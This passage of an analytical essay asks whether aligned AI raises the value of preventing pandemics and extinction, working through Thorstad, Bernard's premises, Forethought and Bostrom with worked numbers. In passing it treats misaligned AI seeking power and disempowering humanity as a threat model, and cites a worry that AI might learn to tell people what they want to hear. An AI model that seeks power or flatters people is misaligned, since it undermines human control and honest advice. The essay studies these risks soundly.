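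Thorstad replies that growth like this rarely lasts. In 1960, a famous model extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Research also tends to get harder as people use up the easy ideas. In the United States, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity from 1971 to 2014, but had to spend far more to do it because their research became eighteen times less productive.

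METR estimates that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic, which is some evidence that AI can offset this effect. But a doubling is much less than growth sustained over several orders of magnitude.

However, not all of the security mechanisms need an intelligence explosion. Large numbers of AI systems somewhat better than human experts might be able to design filters, run detectors and inspect weapons sites. An AI that dominates every rival, or keeps an institution stable for a million years, would probably need to be much more capable. So if Thorstad is right, AI could still make the world safer, but it would be harder to justify an estimate of later risk as low as 0.01% per century.

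### Dangers that could remain

Alignment does not reconcile governments with each other. If two hostile powers each have an AI that does what they intend, each gets better at fighting. AI would also help them invent weapons, and Bernard lists the possibility that new dangers arrive faster than people can learn to control them, even with aligned AI.

A single power avoids that contest but makes misuse far more serious. Bernard worries about terrorists, and about people who use AI to take a larger share of the world's wealth without creating any more. Some controllers might mean no harm but not want to spread beyond Earth, which would rule out the largest futures.

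The AI could also lose its alignment later. Suppose each generation of AI lasts ten years and designs the next, and each handover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going fatally wrong. That adds up to about 1% per century, ten times the risk assumed in most of the examples.

A danger that humanity faces once weakens the argument much less than a recurring one. One commenter on Thorstad's work compared this to the difference between a sailor who could fall overboard at any moment and one who could fall only while putting up the sail. Suppose aligned AI makes the future worth 999*v*, but with a 30% chance that whoever controls it sets up a permanent, worthless tyranny at the start. The expected value falls to 699*v*. If there is instead a 1% chance every century that someone sets up such a tyranny, it falls to 90*v*.

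That arithmetic favours accepting a large one-time risk to remove a small recurring one. Creating a single all-powerful authority would make this trade-off, but it is dangerous because anything that makes good government permanent can also make bad government permanent, and a future under tyranny might have negative value.

Another reader thought permanently high risk was implausible. At some point, civilisation will reach what Bostrom calls technological maturity, when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum possible. It would then face no unexpected new weapons, and could build defences against every threat it knew of. For the risk to stay at 10% per century, there would have to be a threat with no defence, or one whose defence required more resources than any single star system could provide. The reader gave the example of vacuum collapse, a hypothetical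 change in the physics of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, and put the chance that any such threat exists at perhaps 20%.

This is a good reason to doubt that the risk will stay at 20% per century forever. It is a weaker reason to expect a risk of 0.1%, because knowing every weapon doesn't stop people from using one. A software engineer who works in AI replied that if people remain much less intelligent than their AIs, they could lose control of them in any century, however mature their technology.

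### Bernard's eighteen premises

Bernard's 18 premises fall into four groups. He took the first five from Joe Carlsmith's report on AI that seeks power.

| Group | Premises |
| --- | --- |
| High risk now | 1. Advanced AI that can plan and act becomes possible and affordable. 2. People have strong incentives to deploy it. 3. Aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI. 4. Someone deploys misaligned AI that seeks power. 5. Some of it permanently disempowers humanity. 6. Other risks are significant but don't make extinction certain first. |
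| Much lower risk later | 7. Aligned AI can solve the other existential risks. 8. It eliminates the risk from misaligned AI. 9. It stays aligned indefinitely. 10. Bad actors never control it. 11. There are no unknown dangers. |
| A big, good future | 12. Aligned AI produces a lot of value. 13. Human lives, or those of our descendants, are good. 14. Animals' lives are not too bad. 15. Digital minds matter and their lives are not too bad. 16. Humanity doesn't meet aliens. |
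| Ethics | 17. Value adds up across lives. 18. Future lives count for nearly as much as present ones. |

Bernard thinks low credence is reasonable because every premise is controversial to some degree and the conclusion may need most of them. If all 18 are necessary, independent and 50% likely, the chance that all are true is 0.00038%. If each is 75% likely, the chance is 0.56%. He presents these figures as illustrations and admits that the method is open to the *multiple-stage fallacy*, making a claim look improbable by splitting it into many steps and doubting each one separately.

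When a reader asked which premises were weakest, Bernard said he was least sure of the second group, especially whether AI could drastically reduce the other risks and stay aligned almost indefinitely. He thought "no unknown dangers" was probably the least plausible premise in that group, though it is hard to say how probable it is.

Multiplying the probabilities of the second group's premises understates the chance that all of them are true, because they tend to be true or false together. Bernard notes, for example, that an AI that can solve every other existential risk is also more likely to be able to stop misaligned AI. Suppose the five premises are each 50% likely. If they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 3%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is very capable and governments cooperate, and that each premise is 90% likely if so and 10% likely otherwise.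 Each premise is still 50% likely overall, but the chance that all five are true is now about 30%.

The first group causes a different problem when applying the product to the survival argument, because some of its premises could be false in ways that strengthen that argument. If aligned AI is easy to build, premise 3 is false, but *q* is higher and surviving until the transition is worth more. It also helps if misaligned AI never seeks power or never disempowers humanity. Multiplying the probabilities of all 18 premises counts these possibilities as failures. They do count against the view Bernard was assessing, which needs AI risk to be high now.

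Several premises could also be partly met. For example, an AI that left only a 0.01% existential risk per century, from supervolcanoes, could still give humanity an expected future of about 10,000 centuries.

Bernard acknowledges that something other than AI might make humanity safe. If AI has a 30% chance of doing so and some independent development has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 37%, which makes survival more valuable. But the other development would also have been possible without AI, so it raises V_0 and does less to show that AI has increased the value of preventing pandemics.

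### A small chance of safety

Even someone who accepts Bernard's low credence may not be able to ignore the safe case. In Thorstad's model, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16*v* if two dangerous centuries lead to a risk of 0.1% per century, and 0.1*v* if the risk stays at 20% for ever. With 1% credence in the first case and 99% in the second, the cut is worth

0.01 × 16v + 0.99 × 0.1v ≈ 0.26v

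So a 1% chance of lasting safety makes the action 2.6 times as valuable. The result depends as much on r_l, the risk per century after the perils, as on the credence:

| Later risk per century (r_l) | 10% credence | 1% credence | 0.1% credence | 0.001% credence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.25v | 0.12v | 0.10v | 0.10v |
| 0.1% | 1.7v | 0.26v | 0.12v | 0.10v |
| 0.01% | 16v | 1.7v | 0.26v | 0.10v |
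| 0.0001% | 1,600v | 160v | 16v | 0.26v |

As a rule of thumb, the safe case doubles the value of the action once credence in the safe case is about six times the later risk. For example, the credence needed is about 0.6% if the later risk is 0.1%, and about 6% if it is 1%.

The multiplier has a similar threshold. This example keeps *q* at one half and V_M and V_E at zero, and assumes that aligned AI either lowers the risk to 0.1% per century immediately or leaves it as it would have been without AI. If the risk without AI would have been 20% per century for ever, the multiplier exceeds 1 once aligned AI has a 0.4% chance of bringing lasting safety. If the risk would have been 3% for ever, the chance has to be at least 3.3%. If it would have been 20% for ten centuries and then 0.1%, the chance has to be about 12.5%. If it would have been 20% for only two centuries, the multiplier stays below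 1 even if aligned AI is certain to bring lasting safety.

Shulman concludes that denying the value of a long future requires well over 99% confidence that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state. Thorstad agreed in a forum discussion that, on many assumptions, even a one in a million chance of a short time of perils followed by very low risk would make reducing existential risk astronomically valuable. Whether to act on such small chances is a question for decision theory, but he had other replies.

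He thinks people need a positive argument before they assign the hypothesis even a small probability. According to the hypothesis, existential risk was moderate for a while, has recently risen, and will soon fall to almost nothing and stay there forever. Few quantities in nature behave like that, and without a specific reason to expect it, he might give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, or even in a billion. A commenter replied that general grounds alone might justify 90% to 99.9% confidence that the hypothesis is false, but no more. The remaining 0.1% to 10% would be enough to matter if the later risk is low.

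Thorstad also prefers to weaken the case for longtermism gradually. Suppose someone believes that the best work for the distant future is 10^15 times better than the best work for the present. If they give the time of perils a one in 100,000 chance, the multiplier falls to 10^10. Doubts about moral theory cut it to 10^9, and the possibility that the future will be bad cuts it to 10^8. The survival argument only needs a multiplier above 1, though the last two cuts alone would take a multiplier of 50 below that. But some of these doubts largely cancel out, because a reason to think the future will be bad may lower V_0 as well as V_A.

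Thorstad's most telling reply is that the value of safety depends on whether the risk stays very low or later rises again. Suppose that after two dangerous centuries the risk is 0.1% per century, except that every tenth century it returns to 20%. The safe period is then worth 47*v* instead of 999*v*, and the 10% cut is worth 0.8*v* instead of 16*v*. Thorstad sees little reason to expect permanent safety without superintelligent AI, because people will invent new weapons and more reckless leaders will come to power. The survival argument therefore works only if AI can keep the risk low through every later crisis, including those that AI itself creates.

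## How large and how good would the future with aligned AI have to be?

Safety makes the future long, but a long future could still be small or miserable. Three factors determine the value of the future with aligned AI:

V_A = N × D × w

*N* is the average number of people, or other beings whose lives matter, alive at one time. *D* is the expected length of the future, and *w* is the average value of a year of one such life. With V_M and V_E at zero, the multiplier is

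q × N × D × w / V_0

so doubling any of the three doubles the multiplier.

The planner in the earlier examples put V_A at 100 and V_0 at 1. She might have chosen 100 because she expected aligned AI to bring ten times the population, for five times as long, with lives twice as good. If the population were no larger than without AI, V_A would be 10 and the multiplier would fall from 50 to 5. But with *q* at one half, the multiplier exceeds 1 whenever V_A is above 2, so a future slightly more than twice as long would be enough, even with no more people and no better lives.

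Multiplying the future's average size by its average quality can overestimate its expected value, because larger futures may tend to be worse. Suppose that aligned AI is equally likely to lead to a small future of excellent lives (size 1, quality 1) or a huge one of lives barely worth living (size 1,000, quality 0.01). The expected value is 5.5, but multiplying the averages gives about 253.

### Where the very large numbers come from

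Nick Bostrom's essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) popularised estimates of how many minds people could eventually support with the resources they could reach in space. Bostrom concluded that someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should care far more about reaching that future safely than about reaching it soon.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, put the number of galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect at 20 billion, and MacAskill elsewhere gives about 10^22 stars. The sun produces about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth. If every reachable star were as bright as the sun and minds could live on its whole output, the future could be about 2 × 10^31 times the size of a civilisation that lives on Earth's sunlight. Most stars are dimmer than the sun, but even a billionth of a billionth of that figure would make the future 20 trillion times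 the size of such a civilisation.

The largest estimates of the future's size depend on digital minds, because biological people would need enormous habitats to use most of a star's output, while computers could run almost anywhere there is power. These estimates therefore assume, though nobody yet knows how to check, that software can be conscious, that its experiences matter as much as ours, and that its life can be good.

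They also assume that someone settles space. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this looks feasible and even likely, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI sets off an industrial explosion. But settling distant places takes so long that even a small risk per century adds up. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so spreading from one side to the other takes at least 1,000 centuries. A civilisation with an existential risk of 0.1% per century has a 37% chance of lasting that long, and about a 1 in 70 billion chance of lasting long enough to reach Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, which is 2.5 million light-years away. Counting billions of galaxies in V_A therefore assumes either that the risk is far below 0.1% per century or that disasters stay local once settlements are far enough apart.

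Even if all of this is right, settling other galaxies may not raise the multiplier. Many longtermists, like Ben in the earlier example, expected humanity to settle space anyway, so their V_0 already included the galaxies. Starting the expansion a few centuries earlier with aligned AI would add very little to a future of billions of years.

### Obedient does not mean good

An aligned AI will competently carry out what the people in charge of it intend, even if that is cruel or mediocre. The quality of the future therefore depends on what they want, and *No Easy Eutopia* gives reasons to expect them to get a lot wrong.

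Moorhouse and MacAskill value extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and a "mostly great" future is worth at least 0.5. They define these values through gambles, so a future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin flip between a best feasible future and extinction would be better than that future for certain.

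They then describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live in freedom and abundance, war is over, nature has recovered and animals hardly suffer. Most people would call that mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could lose most of the value within reach through a single mistake that its inhabitants never notice:

- People might own digital beings as they own software today. Or they might give them votes, be outnumbered at once and lose control of the future, which would be a catastrophe if human values have special importance.
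- People might fill the future with machines in a state of bliss when what matters is friendship, knowledge and achievement, or the other way round.
- The first companies or states to reach other star systems might keep them, so that a handful of people decide what happens to nearly everything.
- The first generation able to fix its values for good might do so before thinking them through.

History gives some support to this pessimism. Most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies that practised slavery, subjugated women or punished people with great cruelty, and often even the victims did not see these practices as wrong. Moorhouse and MacAskill blame prevailing moral beliefs rather than a lack of resources, so abundance might not fix today's equivalent mistakes. They count factory farming among those mistakes.

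A toy model shows how much of a future's value one mistake could remove. Suppose that the value of a future is the product of five independent factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average future is worth only 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile, used here as the best feasible one, is worth 0.48. The average future is therefore worth about 6.5% as much as the best feasible one, and only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as that best one.

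This result depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. A society wise enough to get one factor right would probably do better on the others too. If all five factors always had the same value, the average future would achieve 17% of what is feasible and 13% of futures would be mostly great. That 13% is still low, but it is more than eight times the share when the factors are independent.

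Aligned AI might carry out people's values and also improve them by helping people reason. In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session in April 2026, Moorhouse saw no strong reason why AI couldn't reason about morality as people do. But he worried that an AI might learn to tell people what they want to hear, because developers can train a skill most easily when they have plenty of agreed answers to train on, and they don't have these for ethics.

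### Does a mediocre future weaken the survival argument?

The future with aligned AI need not be close to the best feasible future, because the multiplier compares V_A only with V_0. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 10 billion units and the average future with aligned AI achieves one hundred-millionth of it. V_A is then 100, and the planner's multiplier is still 50. Moorhouse warned readers not to picture a future worth 0.00001 on his scale as barren, since it could be far better than anything people have known.

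Low quality matters more for the comparison with other work. In MacAskill's calculation, making every surviving future as good as possible did 36 times as much good as removing all risk of catastrophe, but Forethought shows how strongly that figure depends on its inputs:

| Chance of survival | Value of surviving futures, as a share of the best | Scale of the quality problem relative to the survival problem |
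| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

A reader of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill's post announcing the essays, objected to the comparison on the grounds that humanity's survival is far from certain. The reader thought that nobody who had studied AI alignment closely could put the chance of disaster below 10%. MacAskill replied that his own example used 20%. He added that if surviving futures achieve only 10% of the value of the best future, their low quality is a bigger problem than the risk of disaster whenever that risk is below 90%.

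The objection about timing is harder to answer. Forethought concedes that fields such as AI governance took years to develop, and that superintelligence may arrive before comparable work on quality has an effect. It thinks the case for such work is stronger if human-level AI is at least three years away. The limited time before superintelligence is therefore a reason against slow work on quality, just as it is a reason against a vaccine factory that takes fifteen years to build.

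Another questioner in Moorhouse's session doubted that people should aim for a narrow target. If society will probably miss the best futures anyway, people could try to build institutions that reliably move towards better conditions, and settle for a very good future that is easy to keep. This fits the survival argument well, because that argument only requires V_A to be a few times larger than V_0.

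Forethought's most damaging point for the survival argument is that the worlds people save from catastrophe are disproportionately badly run. Suppose that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of existential catastrophe and would achieve 19% of the best feasible value if it survived. A badly run world has a 38% risk and would achieve 1%. The average value given survival is 10% across the two kinds of world. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth 1.9% on average. If the planner's V_A falls in the same proportion, her multiplier drops from 50 to 9.5.

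How far this applies depends on the danger, because a nuclear war is strong evidence of how well people govern themselves and an asteroid is not. A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* also doubted that dangerous worlds are always worse. The commenter argued that competition between scientists, companies and countries has driven much of human progress and also drives AI risk. A world under one all-powerful authority might be safer but achieve less.

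### The Existential Choices debate

During the Effective Altruism Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (March 2025), users debated and voted on whether an extra person or donation does more good by reducing the chance of "our" extinction than by improving the futures in which we survive. "Our" referred to intelligent life originating on Earth, so a world run by AI could count as survival even if every human was dead. That wording confused many voters, and at least one openly ignored it.

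The best argument for prioritising survival was that its effects are permanent. Extinction lasts forever, and so does the effect of surviving a time of perils, if that time is ending. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), the philosopher Andreas Mogensen said that the effects of trying to change values and institutions are far more likely to fade over time. Several voters in *Discussion Thread* also doubted that anyone knows how to improve the distant future. One pointed out that people a century ago would have aimed at futures we now find objectionable, whereas most moral outlooks favour preventing extinction.

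MacAskill replied to Mogensen that the future could become fixed in other ways. AI could enforce an institution indefinitely or keep a ruler alive, and whoever holds a star system might be able to defend it against anyone. He thought such a lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

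Like MacAskill, people who make the survival argument expect AI to keep the world stable for a very long time, so they should find his answer hard to dismiss.

MacAskill also argued that survival attracts more help. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million, so by that measure avoiding a 0.1% chance of everyone in the country dying would be worth over $1 trillion to the United States. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that distant galaxies are used well. Two participants objected that officials designed the $10 million figure for small safety decisions and that it doesn't measure what a country would pay to avoid extinction. Even without that figure, surely most people want to stay alive and few have thought about how distant galaxies are used.

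The forum user jackva questioned whether comparing the two goals is useful, because few projects predictably help with one and not the other (*jackva's quick takes*). This is truer of AI governance than of pandemic prevention, since a stockpile of masks helps people survive but does little to improve their values.

Most of the debate was about which work is better, so it bears on whether other work *outweighs* pandemic prevention. But some voters thought the future would be worse than nothing. If they were right, the survival argument itself would fail, because improving the chance of reaching that future would do harm.

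### Futures worse than nothing

Let *G* be the value of a good future with aligned AI, *b* the chance that the future is a bad one instead, and *k* how bad the bad future is compared with how good the good one is. If *k* is 1, they are equally far from zero in opposite directions. Then

V_A = G × [1 − b(1 + k)]

V_A reaches zero when *b* equals 1/(1 + *k*). If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, a 50% chance of the bad future cancels all the value. If it is nine times as bad, a 10% chance is enough, and if it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is.

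A larger future does little to offset the risk of a bad one. With *G* at 100 and *k* at 1, the planner's multiplier falls below 1 when the chance of a bad future passes 49%. Raising *G* to 10,000 would move that limit only to 49.99%. A very large *G* can make up for a low *q*, but it multiplies suffering as much as happiness.

Digital minds probably matter most here, because they could outnumber everyone else. Suppose that 99% of the population is digital, that a year of human life is worth 1, and that a year of digital life is worth −0.02, slightly worse than not existing. The average is then about −0.01, because the very happy human minority is too small to outweigh the digital majority. A commenter on MacAskill's post noted that people would often create digital minds in order to use them, which is a reason to worry about how those minds would fare. Developers might avoid the problem by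 building workers that feel nothing, but only if someone learns how to tell which systems have feelings.

Animal farming is the clearest present case of an industry that causes vast suffering to give people something they want. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. An aligned AI would make animal farming cheaper and larger if its owners asked for that, or replace it if they preferred meat grown without animals. Nobody knows which is more likely. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) announced a debate for March 2026 on whether a world where AI goes well for humans would, by default, go well for other sentient beings.

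The suffering of wild animals probably affects V_A less. Wild animals live only where there is an ecosystem, and digital beings could live in far more places, so wild animals would be a tiny share of the population in a very large future.

A permanent tyranny could also be worse than nothing. In the earlier example, a 30% chance of a tyranny with zero value cut the value of aligned AI from 999*v* to 699*v*. If the tyranny is instead as bad as the good future is good, the value falls to about 400*v*. If it is three times as bad as that, V_A is −200*v*, and surviving until the transition is worse than not surviving.

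There is good reason to think *b* is well below 50%: many people want good lives for themselves and others, and almost nobody wants misery for its own sake. Most suffering is a by-product of getting something else, and a very capable AI should make that suffering easier to avoid. But people mostly don't prevent the suffering on farms, even though they could already avoid much of it at a moderate cost.

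If factory farming would have continued for centuries without AI, its harm lowers V_0 too, so the multiplier may not change much. Mass-produced digital minds are different, because a world without advanced AI probably wouldn't have any.

A negative V_A would be a strong reason to work on the future's quality first, but it wouldn't justify letting a pandemic kill people. A voter who expected the future to be bad said that ordinary rules against lying and killing still apply.

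### If others would take humanity's place

Most of the examples have used a V_E of zero, which assumes that human extinction would leave the reachable universe empty for good. But another species on Earth might develop a civilisation, or aliens might settle the same stars. The strongest version of this idea, Maxime Riché's Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, holds that little value is lost if humanity never creates a space-faring civilisation, because others would use most of the same resources about as well.

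Riché thinks other civilisations would eventually take at least 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and he assumes that they would create 90% as much value from each unit. Multiplying these gives about 75%, the share of the expected value that would remain if humanity died out. Preventing extinction is therefore worth only about a quarter of what it seems to be worth when other civilisations are ignored.

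In the planner's example, reaching the transition is worth 50 units, half of V_A. If others would replace 75% of that, V_E is 37.5 units. An extra percentage point of survival is then worth 0.01 × (50 − 37.5) = 0.125 units instead of 0.5. That is still 12.5 times the 0.01 units she assigned it before she thought about AI or aliens.

If she had considered replacement from the start, the multiplier might not change at all. If others would replace 75% of what humanity achieves, the value of survival falls by three quarters with or without AI, and the ratio between the two stays at 50. Replacement mainly lowers the value of preventing extinction relative to other work. In Riché's model, with a 50% chance of alignment, the value of reducing the risk from nuclear and biological weapons falls from 56% to 14% of the value of raising the chance that humanity's civilisation is aligned. With a 1% chance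 of alignment, it falls from 26% to 6%.

Replacement also makes misaligned AI worse. In an otherwise empty universe, a misaligned AI that spread through space and filled it with something worthless would be worth nothing. If there are other civilisations, it would also take stars from some that might have used them well, which an extinct humanity would not do. So if *q* is low, surviving until the transition could do more harm than good overall.

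The 75% depends on two figures that are open to question. The 84% rests not only on astronomy but also on Riché's assumption that people should choose as though they also controlled the choices of their exact copies elsewhere in the universe, an assumption many decision theorists reject. He calls the 90% speculative. It is based largely on ignorance, since nobody can say whether humans would use the stars better than aliens, and he therefore expects them to do about equally well. That is reasonable for someone who cares only about happiness in general, but much less so for someone who cares about human friendship, art or families, which aliens might not have.

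Nobody has found any sign of another civilisation. If spreading between stars is easy, older civilisations nearby should probably have arrived by now, so their absence suggests that there are few of them. It is weaker evidence about civilisations that are very distant or don't exist yet, which would have billions of years to get here if humanity disappeared. The largest estimates of *N* also tend to go with a higher replacement rate, because the easier it is to settle billions of galaxies, the more likely another civilisation is to do it.

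A pandemic that killed every human could leave other mammals unharmed, and Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years. Forethought thinks another species would then more likely than not build a civilisation. Mogensen finds it reasonably plausible that another species would almost never do so. Eyes and wings evolved many times, but only one lineage in the history of life has built up technology over generations. MacAskill put the chance at perhaps 1–5% that a catastrophe this century wipes out humanity and most other mammals and that no technological species ever follows.

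Forethought estimates about a 50% chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if nobody from Earth did. If a new intelligent species on Earth is also 50% likely to replace us, and the two routes are independent, the chance of some replacement is 75%, which happens to match Riché's figure. But a new species would have to survive its own nuclear weapons and build aligned AI, so the share of value it replaces should be lower. If each route has a 10% chance, the total is 19%, and preventing extinction loses at most a fifth of its value. Given how little anyone knows, a range from about 10% to 75% seems fair.

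### Varying the assumptions

The table starts from the planner's case: *q* is one half, the future with aligned AI lasts five times as long as the future without it, and misaligned AI is worth nothing. Size and quality are also relative to the future without AI. Bad futures are as bad as good ones are good unless the table says otherwise. The multiplier is

0.5 × 5 × size × quality × [1 − b(1 + k)] × (1 − share replaced)

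This test compares the new value of survival with V_0, the value the planner gave it when she ignored AI, bad futures and replacement. The test is strict because some of those corrections would also have lowered V_0.

| Size | Quality | Chance of a bad future | Share replaced | Multiplier | Reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 50 | Holds |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5 billion | Holds |
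| 1 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 5 | Holds |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | **Fails** |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 2.5 | Holds |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | **Fails** |
| 10 | 2 | 10% | 0% | 40 | Holds |
| 10 | 2 | 40% | 0% | 10 | Holds |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0 | **Fails** |
| 10 | 2 | 10%, ten times as bad | 0% | −5 | **Fails** |
| 1 billion | 2 | 10%, ten times as bad | 0% | −500 million | **Fails** |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 75% | 12.5 | Holds |
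| 10 | 2 | 0% | 99% | 0.5 | **Fails** |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 50% | 1.5 | Holds |
| 2 | 1 | 20% | 75% | 0.75 | **Fails** |

A single doubt about size, quality or replacement has to be extreme to defeat the argument, but several moderate doubts together are enough, as the last row shows. Someone who expects an enormous future can have all of these doubts and still accept the argument. However, a high enough chance of a very bad future could defeat it even for them, so that chance is the most important number for them to estimate accurately.

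## Does the result hold under different views in ethics and decision theory?

The calculations so far add up the value of all the lives in a future and then weight each future by its probability. Many philosophers object to one or both of these steps. To see how much the result depends on them, we can judge a single choice by several standards. A pandemic is about to kill everyone ten years before the transition, and someone can avert it. If they do, the AI at the transition is as likely to be aligned as misaligned, and misaligned AI kills everyone. As before, V_A is 100 and V_0 is 1.

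### The total view

On the total view, the best future is the one with the most wellbeing, summed over everyone who ever lives, so creating a happy person improves the world just as making an existing person happier does. The earlier sections are based on this view, which is why the multiplier is large, at 50.

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies the repugnant conclusion, that enough lives barely worth living are better than a smaller number of excellent ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* presents this as the challenge facing anyone who adopts the view. It arose in an earlier example, where a future of size 1,000 and quality 0.01 came out ten times as good as one of size 1 and quality 1. Someone who finds that absurd should give less weight to crowded, mediocre futures. That would lower V_A, but perhaps not by much if aligned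 AI would mostly produce long and excellent lives.

### If only existing people count

On person-affecting views, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. People who would never exist lose nothing, so the future populations of distant galaxies don't count, and extinction is bad because it kills about eight billion people. These views therefore reverse Parfit's comparison. A war that kills 99% of humanity is roughly 99% as bad as one that kills everyone, and it matters much less whether the survivors' descendants rebuild.

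The multiplier may still hold, because people alive today could gain a great deal from aligned AI themselves. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only those gains. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since about 170,000 people now die every day.

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only alternative is never launching, launching now raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, where *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any *x* below 97%. He says that a fairly early launch would clearly raise life expectancy,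 though the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says only that this is plausible.

Bostrom asks when to deploy superintelligence, and he doesn't work out what it is worth to prevent a pandemic. Applying his model to that choice is an inference, but a short one, because he already counts the people who die while waiting. If AI arrives after *t* years and kills everyone with probability *P*, a person's expected remaining years are

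E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P)/m₁

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death before AI (1/40) and m₁ is the risk afterwards (1/1,400). The part before the plus sign is the time the person can expect to live before the transition. The rest is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the years that follow.

With *t* = 10 and *P* = 0.5, this comes to 9 + 545 = 554 years. Someone who dies in the pandemic loses 554 expected years instead of 40, so the multiplier is about 14. It depends heavily on how long and how good life becomes:

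| Life expectancy after aligned AI | Quality of life, relative to now | Multiplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 1 | 14 |
| 1,400 years | 2 | 27 |
| 60 years | 1 | 0.8 |
| 60 years | 2 | 1.4 |
| 60 years | 10 | 6 |

Bostrom includes the 60-year case to cover the possibility that medicine never solves ageing. In that case, if quality of life doesn't improve, the tolerable risk from launching immediately falls from 97% to 33%.

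For example, a 40-year-old woman might live to 80 without AI. With AI, she has a 50% chance of living to 120 because it is aligned, and a 50% chance of being killed at 50 because it is misaligned. If a pandemic kills her now, she loses ten certain years and a 50% chance of another 70. Her expected loss is 45 years, compared with 40 without AI, so the multiplier is 1.1. It falls to 0.9 if aligned AI would extend her life only to 100. On a person-affecting view, the reversal therefore requires radical life extension, a much better life, or a high chance of alignment.

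Even with a multiplier of 14, this argument differs from the one on the total view because it applies to every early death. A child saved by a malaria net also gets a chance of reaching the transition, so malaria prevention gains about as much as pandemic prevention, whereas on the total view it gained nothing. By Bostrom's figures, about 22% of people alive today will die of ordinary causes within ten years. Ord's estimates imply a chance of about 0.35% that pandemics or nuclear war cause an existential catastrophe in that time. Someone who wants existing people to live to see aligned AI might do better to work on an ordinary cause of death, such as heart disease.

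The arrival date of aligned superintelligence also matters more on the person-affecting view. The multiplier is 16 if superintelligence arrives in three years and 9 if it arrives in thirty, because more of the people saved would die of something else first. On the total view, the date made no difference to the value of averting extinction this year.

Bostrom finds that the best pause before deployment gets shorter if the world becomes more dangerous during the pause, for example because near-superintelligent AI spreads the ability to make bioweapons. Preventing pandemics would then make it less dangerous to wait for better-aligned AI. The effect is probably modest, since even doubling the death rate shortens his recommended pauses only a little.

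Some philosophers think person-affecting views reach much further into the future than this. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen argue that even a small chance of anti-ageing treatments or uploading minds to computers could make the far future the main thing that matters for a person alive today. Others try to limit these views to the short term. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019) describes an argument by Michael Plant, who counts only people who will exist whatever we choose. Nearly anything we do will soon change who meets whom and which children are born, so his view excludes almost everyone born later on Earth. But it might include large populations elsewhere. Distant aliens, if there are any, will exist whatever we do about pandemics, and a surviving humanity could one day help or harm them.

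On intermediate views, where future people count for less than existing ones, the multiplier usually stays close to its value on the total view. For example, if every future life counts for a tenth as much, V_A and V_0 both fall by about nine tenths.

### If suffering comes first

Some people think suffering matters more than happiness of the same intensity. Suppose the V_A of 100 consists of 110 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If suffering counts five times as much as happiness, V_A falls to 60 and the multiplier to 30. At eleven times, V_A is zero, and at twenty times, it is −90 and surviving until the transition does more harm than good.

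This example keeps V_0 at 1, but suffering would probably lower V_0 as well. If the futures with and without AI contained happiness and suffering in the same proportions, both values would turn negative together and the multiplier would still be 50, but it would mean that survival had become fifty times worse. People who give priority to suffering should therefore consider the value of survival directly instead of the multiplier.

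An asymmetric person-affecting view can have the same effect. Many people feel that we have no duty to create happy lives but do have a duty not to create miserable ones. Averting the pandemic gives eight billion people 554 expected years each, or about 4.4 trillion life-years. Suppose it also leads to a future with ten billion people alive at a time for 100,000 years. If 1% of those life-years are miserable, that is 10 trillion years of misery, and on this view nothing good in the other 99% offsets it.

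However, a virus that killed every human wouldn't end all suffering, because wild animals would still starve and be eaten, with nobody left who might one day help them. If aligned AI would reduce that suffering without creating more elsewhere, even someone who cares only about suffering should want humanity to reach the transition. On these views, the multiplier can be large, zero or negative, depending on the chance of a very bad future.

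### If later years count for less

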